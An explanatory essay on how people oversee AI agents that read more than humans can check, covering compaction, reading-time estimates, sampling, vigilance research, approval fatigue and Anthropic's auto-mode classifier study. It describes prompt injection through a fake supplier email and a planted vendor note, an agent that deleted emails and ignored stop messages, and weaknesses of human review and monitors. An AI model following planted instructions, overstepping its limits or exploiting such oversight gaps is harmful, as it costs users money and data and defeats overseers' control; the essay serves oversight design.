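# Overseeing AI agents that read more than people can check

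## What an AI agent reads and what its supervisor must check

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. It chooses each step based on the result of the previous one, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next. An agent can search a mailbox, open files, run programs and send messages, and it sometimes spends money. People use agents to write software, handle correspondence, do research and process paperwork, and the agents often work for minutes or hours with nobody watching.

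A human supervisor is still responsible for an agent's results, such as the programmer who started it or the finance manager whose department runs it every month. The agent reads far more text than its supervisor does, and its actions depend on what it reads, so a supervisor who sees only the actions often can't tell which ones are right.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Anthropic makes the Claude models and a coding agent, Claude Code. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how the loop runs in Codex, the coding agent of its rival OpenAI, and other agents work in much the same way:

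1. A program that surrounds the model puts together standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends the lot to the model.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a *tool call*, which is a request for an action such as opening a file or running a command.
3. The program carries out the action and adds what comes back, the *tool result*, to the end of the text.
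4. The program sends the whole text, now longer, to the model again, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer with no tool call in it.

A *run* is one agent's work on one task from start to finish. Its *transcript* is the step-by-step record of the instructions, the tool calls and results, and any *visible reasoning*, meaning the text a model writes while working out what to do. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a small run in which a user asks an agent to fix some failing software tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success. Bigger tasks involve dozens of tool calls, and Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds before it hands control back to the user.

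The model retains nothing between calls, so Codex sends it the entire conversation every time. At step 40, the model therefore still receives an email that the agent opened at step 3, in the same stream of text as the user's request. Labels mark which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool and indicate how much weight each should carry. These labels are only guidance, so a command inside a tool result can still change what the model does next.

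### What fills the context

The *context* is all the text and images the model has in front of it when it chooses its next step. The user's own words make up very little of it. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a short Claude Code session, with illustrative sizes in tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and a note of what the user's screen shows for each item. Added up, the items come to this:

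| What enters the context | Tokens | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions, project rules, tool lists and saved notes, all loaded before the user types | 7,850 | Nothing |
| Four files the agent opens | 6,900 | One line each |
| Search results and test output | 1,800 | A brief mention |
| The agent's explanations and edits | 3,400 | Everything |
| A report from a sub-agent | 420 | One line |
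| The user's two typed requests | 85 | Everything |
| Other items, such as extra rules and formatting messages | 1,770 | Mostly one line or nothing |

The user sees about 3,700 of some 22,200 tokens in full, or one in six. A programmer may not mind, since the files are their own and easy to open. Users have more reason to mind when the agent reads web pages and incoming mail, because strangers write them.

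Saved notes are a form of memory. OpenClaw's *Context*, the documentation for an agent that people run on their own computers, explains that memory can be stored on disk and reloaded later, while context is only what is in the model's current window. So something an agent read last week can influence what it does today. A sub-agent is a second agent that the main agent starts to do part of the job, with its own separate context. In the simulated session, the sub-agent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns 420. The main agent then acts on material that neither it nor the supervisor has read, and the supervisor is two steps away from that material.

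Every model has a limit on the size of its context. When a run approaches the limit, the program replaces older material with a summary, which is called *compaction*. In Anthropic's simulation, about 14,400 tokens of conversation shrink to about 1,700. The summary keeps the user's requests, the files examined and the outstanding tasks, but drops the full tool results and the intermediate reasoning. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the program reloads with every request. A supervisor also cannot always read everything that is kept. In Codex, for example, the compacted context includes an encrypted item.

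Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had an instruction lost this way in February 2026. She had told an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. In her account, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. It began deleting emails and carried on after she sent messages at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 telling it to stop. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Yue had to run to the computer to halt it, and that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. This is one person's account, but it matches the failure that Anthropic warns of. Testing on a small inbox could hardly have exposed the failure, because the amount of mail triggered it.

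### Sixty payments and one email

In an invented example, a firm gives an agent access to its accounts mailbox, which holds 2,000 emails, and asks it to pay the month's invoices. The agent searches the mailbox, opens messages and attachments, matches invoices to orders and makes 60 payments. One email, apparently from a packaging supplier, contains an invoice for €4,200, a notice that the supplier has changed banks, and a request to pay this and all later invoices into the new account listed in the email. The agent pays the €4,200 into that account.

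The finance manager gets a list of 60 rows, each with a supplier, an invoice number, an amount and an account number. Nothing about the packaging supplier's row stands out. The firm does buy from this supplier and does owe it €4,200, and the account number doesn't look unusual. To check the payment, the manager would have to read the email behind it and confirm that the supplier really sent it, perhaps by phone. Since the list doesn't show which rows need this check, the manager would have to do it for all 60. This would still miss any invoice the agent overlooked, because that invoice wouldn't be on the list. Finding it would mean going through the mailbox, which would take more than thirty hours at a minute per email.

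Asking the agent to explain itself is of limited help. "Paid to the updated account, as per the supplier's email" would be true, but it would rely on the same email that caused the problem. Explanations can also be false. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve people work with a web-browsing agent whose interface showed a written log next to a live view of the browser. In one food order, the log recorded three items added to the cart, but the cart held two. The participant believed the log, even though the evidence against it was on the same screen. As the study points out, users can correct an error only after finding it.

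Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more generally in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, and that the intermediate material arrives faster than people can meaningfully review it. Some tasks are easier to check than this suggests. If the firm keeps a trustworthy register of suppliers' bank accounts, comparing the 60 rows with it clears most of them in seconds and shows which don't match. The register helps because it does not come from the mailbox. But plenty of the work people give agents, such as summarising a dispute or choosing which messages deserve a reply, has no register to compare with.

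### Error, misbehaviour and compromise

Suppose the manager does spot the strange account number. There are at least three ways it could have got there.

It may be an honest error. Perhaps another supplier with a similar name changed banks, and the agent applied the notice to the wrong supplier. It may be *misbehaviour*, which means that the agent acted against what its user or operator wanted with no outsider steering it. Perhaps the firm's instructions allowed payments only to accounts on the register, the register had a gap, and the agent took a number from an email to finish the job. Or it may be *compromise*, which means that someone other than the user or operator steered the agent. Perhaps a fraudster wrote the email, a trick long used on human clerks, and the agent did what it said. This kind of attack is called *prompt injection*. The attacker plants instructions in material that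 an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) divides the causes of dangerous actions slightly differently, into overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model pursuing its own goal. Overeagerness and misalignment both count as misbehaviour in the sense used above, though they are very different things to discover about an agent. The categories can be hard to separate in practice. In one case Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computer cluster, and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. This could be a mistake about which job the user meant, or an overeager failure to ask.

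Anthropic holds that blocking the action is the right defence whether the cause is error, compromise or misbehaviour. This seems right at the moment of action, since €4,200 sent to the wrong account is gone whatever the reason. Afterwards, the firm's response depends on the cause. If the agent made an error, the firm needs a clearer register or clearer instructions. If the agent was compromised, the firm has to find every other agent that read the email and distrust whatever this agent did later in the run, because the planted text stayed in its context. If the agent misbehaved, the firm has reason to doubt the same model's other runs, including those in which no outsider planted anything. A supervisor cannot identify the cause from the payment list, but may be able to from the transcript if it includes the email. Even then, telling error from misbehaviour can depend on the agent's visible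 reasoning, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that such reasoning does not always reflect what drove an action.

### What oversight requires

Overseeing an agent means observing what it does, judging whether that is acceptable, and being able to intervene in time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a similar but fuller definition in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, and add that oversight should be judged by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a manager who opens and signs the list every month has not overseen anything if the same wrong payments still go out.

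*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) breaks the requirement into four conditions. The overseer needs the power to avert the harm, knowledge of when and how to use that power, enough self-control to act, and the intention to do so. The finance manager lacks only the knowledge. Yue had the knowledge and the intention, but her messages had no effect, so she lacked the power to stop the agent until she reached the machine. Even that power may not be enough. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that emergency stops and rollbacks might fail with agents that work at superhuman speed or take irreversible actions.

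Supervisors can step in at several points, and each costs them something different.

**Before an action**, the program can pause between the tool call and its execution. A *permission prompt* then asks a person to allow or refuse the action, or a *monitor*, an automated check that is usually another AI model, decides. In the invoice case, this is the only point before the money leaves the firm's account. Claude Code used to ask a person by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that an automated check took over that role on most plans in August 2026. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

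After a run, the supervisor can examine the results and the complete transcript without keeping an agent waiting for an answer. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, who talked most about this kind of review and rarely watched an agent live. One likely reason is that they gave their agents small, quick tasks. Late review also suits software because a developer can usually fix code before anyone relies on it, whereas a completed bank transfer is much harder to reverse.

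Some problems show up only across many runs. The same new account number may appear under two unrelated suppliers, or the same email may turn up in the mailboxes of ten firms, without any single run looking odd. By the time someone notices the pattern, some of the payments have already gone out.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour. They argue that approving every item would defeat the purpose of having the agent, while reviewing overall patterns is too coarse and comes too late. They propose that the supervisor also set rules before the run, including conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Some of the developers in the interviews already had similar rules, listing things the agent must never delete. For the invoices, the rule might be to pay no account that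 is missing from the register. Where the rule is kept matters a good deal, because Yue also set a rule in advance, but it existed only as a sentence in the context, and compaction removed it. If the payment software itself rejects unregistered accounts, the rule holds whatever the agent has read or lost from its context.

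## Estimating how much there is to review and what a person can manage

Before an agent starts work, a supervisor can estimate how much there will be to read by multiplying the number of items the agent may open by their average length. The accounts mailbox in the invoice example holds 2,000 emails. If they average 500 tokens each, including attachments, the total is 1 million tokens. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, so the mailbox contains about 750,000 words. At 240 words a minute, one person would need about 52 hours to read it once.

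### How firm the estimate is

The reading speed is the best-supported number in that sum. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and arrived at an average of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction. Most adults fall between 175 and 300, and people reading English as a second language are slower. The range matters over a whole mailbox:

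| Reader | Words a minute | Hours for 750,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 175 | 71 |
| Average | 240 | 52 |
| Fast | 300 | 42 |
| Scanning for particular words | 650 | 19 |

The scanning speed is an older estimate that Brysbaert reports. Scanning only helps a reviewer who already knows which words to look for, and a search function finds those words faster. None of these times includes phoning a supplier or considering whether an email is genuine.

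The figure of 500 tokens is an assumption, which a supervisor can replace by measuring perhaps 50 emails picked at random. The mean is the right average to use because a few long contracts can contain more tokens than hundreds of short replies.

The number of words per token varies between models. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, quotes Anthropic's warning that its Opus 4.7 model turns the same text into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. AI Toolbox puts 1 million tokens on Anthropic's newer models at about 555,000 words, which matches the top of that range and would take 39 hours to read. The emails are the same length however they are tokenized, so counting words directly is safer where possible.

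Usage figures on a bill can greatly overstate how much there is to review, because the program re-sends the whole context at every step and the same text is counted each time. If each of 100 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the run contains 200,000 tokens of text, but the model processes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 10.1 million. Ward (2026), in *Tokens*, counted 1.55 billion tokens over 7,426 requests to a coding agent, an average of about 208,000 per request, and most of that was probably repetition. The count also left out sub-agents. A reviewer would need to count each item once and then add whatever the sub-agents read.

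Code and raw program output take longer to read than prose. A reader of code has to work out what each name refers to and track values that change from line to line, and one wrong character can matter. Program output often consists of hundreds of near-identical lines, so it is easy to skip the one that differs. A common rule of thumb among software engineers is to review 300 to 500 lines of code an hour. At 400 lines an hour and ten tokens a line, a reviewer covers 4,000 tokens an hour, whereas an average reader covers about 19,000 tokens of prose. A million tokens of code would therefore take about 250 hours to review.

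*Modern Code Review*, a teaching text for software engineers, recommends that reviewers stop after 60 to 90 minutes because they tire and find fewer defects. At two 90-minute sessions a day, the finance manager would need 17 working days to review the mailbox, and the next month's invoices would be nearly due by then.

### How much current agents read and write

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context window of 1 million tokens for each of the company's four latest models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. The invoice mailbox would roughly fill either window. But an agent can read far more than that in one run, because compaction makes room for new material.

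Agent runs now commonly last most of an hour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports 44 minutes per task for Anthropic's most capable public model on a mixed set of tests. Some runs are much longer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's models took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* describes an earlier model as able to work on its own on tasks lasting several days. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written by early testers, reports single agent threads of billions of tokens, though that figure probably includes a lot of re-sent text.

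A person can't keep up with such a run by watching it. Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5.2 writing 103 tokens a second. That is 3,400 to 4,600 words a minute, depending on how tokens are converted to words, and at least 14 times as fast as an average adult reads. This counts only what the model writes, and agents read much more than they write.

Each supervisor has to count their own agents, because the number working in parallel depends on how people set them up. If ten agents each take in 200,000 tokens of new text a day, one person would need about 104 hours to read it all, which is eight hours of reading for each of thirteen people.

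### Reading a random sample of runs

Since nobody can read everything, a supervisor might read a random sample of runs. Suppose a share *p* of all runs is bad. One randomly chosen run is fine with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all fine with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad run is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad run, a supervisor must review about 3/*p* randomly chosen runs, where *p* is the fraction of runs that are bad. If one run in 100 is bad, 299 runs are enough. If one in 10,000 is bad, the supervisor must review about 30,000. At ten minutes a run, that takes 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work.

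The formula gives the chance that the sample contains a bad run, but the reviewer still has to recognise it. A reviewer who recognises 70% of bad runs would need a sample of about 43,000 runs. The sample must also be drawn at random from the whole period of interest. Fraudulent emails tend to arrive in bursts, so runs from a quiet week are a poor guide to a busy one.

Random sampling works well for common faults but badly for a single fault in a small batch. A supervisor who reads 300 randomly chosen runs and finds no faults, having missed none, can be fairly confident that fewer than one run in 100 is bad. But if one of the 60 invoice payments is wrong, checking *n* of them at random finds it with probability *n*/60, so the manager would have to check 57 for a 95% chance of finding it. The manager would do better to check every payment to an account the firm has not used before, which may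 be only two or three rows, but must then guess in advance what a bad payment will look like.

### Why a short record can still be hard to judge

Reading time is a good estimate of review effort only if reading the relevant words is enough for a reviewer to understand what happened. It often isn't enough, even when the agent run is short.

The evidence for one decision may be scattered through the transcript. To judge the €4,200 payment, the manager needs the notice of new bank details, an older invoice showing the previous account, and the step at which the agent chose between them. Hundreds of unrelated emails may separate these items. Mitchell and colleagues add that the relevant details can change or disappear during a run, and that even a simple question, such as why an agent chose a particular tool, may be impossible to answer in practice.

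Each step also looks ordinary. The agent opened an email, read an attachment, matched an invoice to an order, copied an account number and made a payment, as it did for the other 59 suppliers. A reviewer who judges one action at a time has no reason to object, because the fault is in how the account number relates to its source.

The reviewer also knows less than the agent about the work being reviewed. When the agent pays the packaging supplier, it has the order, the delivery note and the earlier correspondence in its context, while the manager has only a row in a list. Software developers have the same trouble with code they didn't write. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who became less familiar with the code they had to review and relied on shortcuts, such as assuming an agent would follow its plan. Such shortcuts save time, but they fail when the agent departs from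 its plan.

Speed makes this worse for anyone supervising an agent live. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *Regulating AI Agents* criticises the article for assuming an overseer can make sense of an agent's behaviour in real time. When an agent works at 14 times a person's reading speed, that assumption is hard to defend for anything beyond a short summary of the run.

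### What long watching does to people

Psychologists have studied people who watch for rare faults since the Second World War, when radar operators were missing signals late in their shifts. Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes an experiment in which observers watched a pointer move around a blank dial one step per second. Twelve times in each half-hour it took a double step, which they had to report. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour of a two-hour watch.

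People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found the same effect in professionals in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). They added test cases to the ordinary workload of radiologists screening for breast cancer, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when half the cases in a session showed cancer.

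A third group of experiments concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions or to overlook what it does not flag. For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor simulated flight instruments, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although reliable gauges in front of them contradicted it.

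In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation also has a slower effect, but did not test this in an experiment. In the industrial plants Bainbridge considered, machines had taken over routine control. The operators' remaining job was to step in when something unusual happened, but they no longer did the daily work that had kept their skills fresh. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and cite early evidence that sustained use of AI weakens critical thinking and the ability to notice abnormalities. In the invoice example, a manager who hasn't matched an invoice for two years may no longer know which suppliers usually change their details.

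Some of these results apply to agent transcripts better than others. Mackworth's observers could not slow the pointer down or look back, but someone reading a transcript can do both. The half-hour figure therefore can't be used to estimate how long a reviewer can work, although the advice to limit code reviews to 60 or 90 minutes suggests that careful readers tire too. The baggage experiments involved quick decisions about pictures, and some of the misses were probably slips. Fleck and Mitroff found in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that the effect largely vanished in a simple task once people could correct their last answer. The radiologists' results are harder to dismiss. One likely cause, which also applies to text, is that people who almost never find anything come to expect nothing and stop looking sooner.

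Automation bias is the closest match. The students could see correct information but believed the machine instead, as did the participant who trusted an agent's log over the shopping cart on the same screen. Still, Skitka's 65% shouldn't be used to estimate how transcript reviewers will perform. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks, and that studies of real overseers are only beginning. The older experiments give good reason to expect that reviewers will miss faults, but a firm that wants to know how many will have to measure its own reviewers.

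### When agents outnumber their reviewers

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term *oversight saturation* for what happens when agents act faster and in greater volume than their overseers can follow. The activity grows with the number of agents, so a reviewer who copes with one agent may fail with six. Overloaded reviewers start to trust outputs they haven't examined, and repeated approval requests wear them down until they approve by reflex. Eventually they may lose the skills the job requires. Reid and colleagues warn that this can go on long before any visible failure, since a queue of approved items looks the same whether or not anyone has read them.

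A reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each case finishes 40 in an eight-hour day. If the agents produce 50 cases a day, the backlog reaches 200 after 20 working days, which is a full week's work for the reviewer. The reviewer can clear 50 cases a day by spending less than 10 minutes on each, but a count of completed reviews will not show that each one got less time. If the firm doubles the number of agents, the reviewer must finish each case in less than five minutes to keep up.

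*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI output in general, that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity. It proposes limiting how much enters the queue, but points out that something then has to decide which cases a person sees. An AI model that decides by judging the content may make the same errors the review was supposed to catch, while having a person decide uses up the time the limit was meant to save.

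Reid and colleagues accept some sorting, with automated rules for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact ones. They also recommend a maximum load per reviewer. The firm would track how long cases wait, how long reviewers spend on each and how often they overrule the agent. When the load passes the maximum, the firm would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers. Reid and colleagues also suggest reserving a share of decisions for people to make themselves, to maintain the skills that Bainbridge's operators lost.

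When several agents work on one task, their reasoning may be split across several logs, and extra reviewers don't solve this problem. For example, one agent may read the mail, another match the orders and a third make the payments, each passing a short message to the next. Reid and colleagues propose that every handover include a readable record of the objective, the sender, the recipient and the task. Their report analyses risks and possible controls but doesn't measure how well these controls work. Even so, the case for a maximum review load is strong, because without one a firm can't tell when its reviewers are no longer checking the work.

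### The comparison with managing people

Managers have long relied on staff without rereading what those staff read. When a clerk pays the invoices, the finance manager doesn't go through the mailbox afterwards. A manager could reasonably ask why an agent should need more checking than a clerk.

Part of the answer is that a careless clerk may lose a job or a good reference, and a dishonest one may end up in court, so clerks have reason to be careful even when nobody is looking. The agent that made the payment has no career to lose. An AI system, as Reid and colleagues put it, "is not sanctionable and cannot be held answerable for its actions". The firm can complain to the company that sold it the agent, and a contract may provide compensation.

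The clerk and the manager also share background knowledge. Both know that a supplier they have used for ten years rarely changes banks without a phone call, and the manager can guess which invoices a tired clerk is likely to get wrong. An agent's mistakes are harder to predict. Reid and colleagues note that current models can be excellent at one task and poor at another, lose track over long contexts, and respond differently to small changes in wording. Copies of one model also tend to share weaknesses, so an email that fools one agent has a good chance of fooling every agent built on the same model, whereas an email that fools one clerk may not fool another.

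A track record can replace some of this trust. Reid and colleagues raise the possibility of treating an agent like an apprentice and letting evidence of its fitness build up over time. Apprentices are in one way harder to assess, because a firm can run an agent on thousands of old invoices in an afternoon. But the record only applies to similar conditions. Summer Yue's agent behaved well on a small inbox for weeks before it deleted mail from a large one, and a new version of the underlying model can suddenly change an agent's behaviour.

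Besides trusting their clerks, firms limit how much a clerk can pay, require a second person to confirm any change of bank details, and bring in auditors. These controls exist because honest clerks make mistakes and fall for fraudulent emails, and most would work just as well on an agent. A firm that replaces a clerk with an agent and drops the second confirmation is trusting the agent more than it trusted the clerk.

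## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Claude Code's manual mode shows a permission prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The user can allow the action, refuse it, or turn off prompts for a particular kind of command.

If the invoice agent worked this way, the finance manager would answer 60 prompts, each with the same details as a row in the list of payments. The prompts would arrive before any money left, but they wouldn't show that the account number for the €4,200 payment came from an unverified email.

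### What the person sees

Most approval prompts in commercial products display a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs. Some products ask only whether to allow the action and give no context. Prompts for file edits tend to be better because they can show which lines will change.

The text of a command may not show most of what it does. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to delete temporary files and rebuild a program. The command looks up what to delete in a project file called the Makefile. It removes only temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another, but the approval prompt is the same. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents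 damaging files. In 31 of them the prompts showed commands but not their effects, and in 80 the user had switched to automatic approval.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the content of a prompt matters. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. Planted instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request itself is wrong. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt:

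| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

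Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The study is small, so the further gain from stating the consequence could be chance. That gain also disappeared when the fault depended on several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and the same number with the stated consequence. At 33 seconds each, a hundred of the better prompts would take 55 minutes, and people who behaved like these volunteers would still approve about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

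### How people answer

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier in the year. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign of *approval fatigue*, where people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

The 97% is weaker evidence than it looks. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves 99% of commands, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine ones. People also have more reasons to reject a plan than a command. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they interrupt agents. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, while 34% mentioned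 a risky or destructive command. Users often reject a plan just because they wanted something else. So the 39% is good evidence that people think about plans, but it doesn't show that they would notice a danger in one.

Users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule that lets matching shell commands run without a prompt. By Anthropic's count, 5% had allowed every command and another 43% had allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything. About 62% had used a mode that bypasses permissions or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

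Experienced users rely more on automatic approval. The Decoder, reporting earlier Anthropic data, said that new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. However, users who step in after a payment has gone through are too late to prevent it.

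Developers report similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the true figures are probably worse.

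Being careful in general doesn't seem to help much either. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. Such approvals were more common among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts. A firm that warns its staff about dangerous commands shouldn't expect this to change how they answer prompts.

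### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also measured how people respond when a permission prompt shows a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run it, because only the text had changed.

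The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an AI model called a *classifier* decides whether to allow an action. It blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
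|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a command had to get past both the classifier and the human tester, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier would have stopped alone.

The testers were especially poor at catching the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They refused 14.6% of the dangerous commands it blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If the testers' failures had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6. Some dangerous commands are presumably hard for both to recognise.

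Testers also got worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse 3% of all prompts, harmless ones included. The two groups differ, but late-session testers did little better than someone refusing commands at random at that rate.

The 13.6% catch rate may not hold for human reviewers in general. The testers had no stake in the code, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing could go wrong in a test environment. An engineer with access to a live customer database has more reason to read the prompt. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the result doesn't show whether a small group would refuse nearly every dangerous command or everyone would refuse about one in seven. That difference matters to a firm choosing its reviewers. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers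 refused harmless commands, which a full comparison would need.

The rarity of the danger probably mattered too. Hossain's volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the barest prompt, but half of the requests they saw were unsafe. This fits the finding that baggage screeners miss more when targets are rare, although Hossain's and Anthropic's studies differ in too many ways to prove that rarity had an effect. Anthropic's design is more realistic in this respect because dangerous commands are rare in ordinary work.

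Finally, Anthropic was measuring its own product. It also wrote the classifier's rules about what counts as dangerous, and those rules probably cover the commands that look clearly dangerous to Anthropic. Willison, who doesn't sell the product, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11% of the commands. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for any of these objections to reverse for people clicking through routine prompts. How well a careful engineer would do on a handful of prompts about their own systems is still unknown.

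### The comparison in real use

Anthropic supports the experiment with data from real sessions. For sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, it used a model to grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

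Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions in both modes and ten sessions in each caused serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, so outsiders can't rule this out.

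Users also chose their own mode, and those who stayed with manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Many users had written broad allow-rules, which apply in manual mode but which auto mode suspends, so some of the harmful commands in the "manual" sessions may never have produced a prompt. The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence about how people use the two modes, but poor evidence about human judgement.

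### How the automatic check decides

Auto mode handles each action in a fixed order, which Anthropic sets out in its documentation:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which allow, refuse or ask about particular actions. It ignores allow-rules that are broad enough to let any code run.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder, with exceptions for protected files and for the first read outside that folder.
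3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

After repeated blocks, Claude Code switches from auto mode back to manual approval. Auto mode resumes when a person approves the pending action. In a run with nobody to ask, Claude Code skips the blocked action and keeps working.

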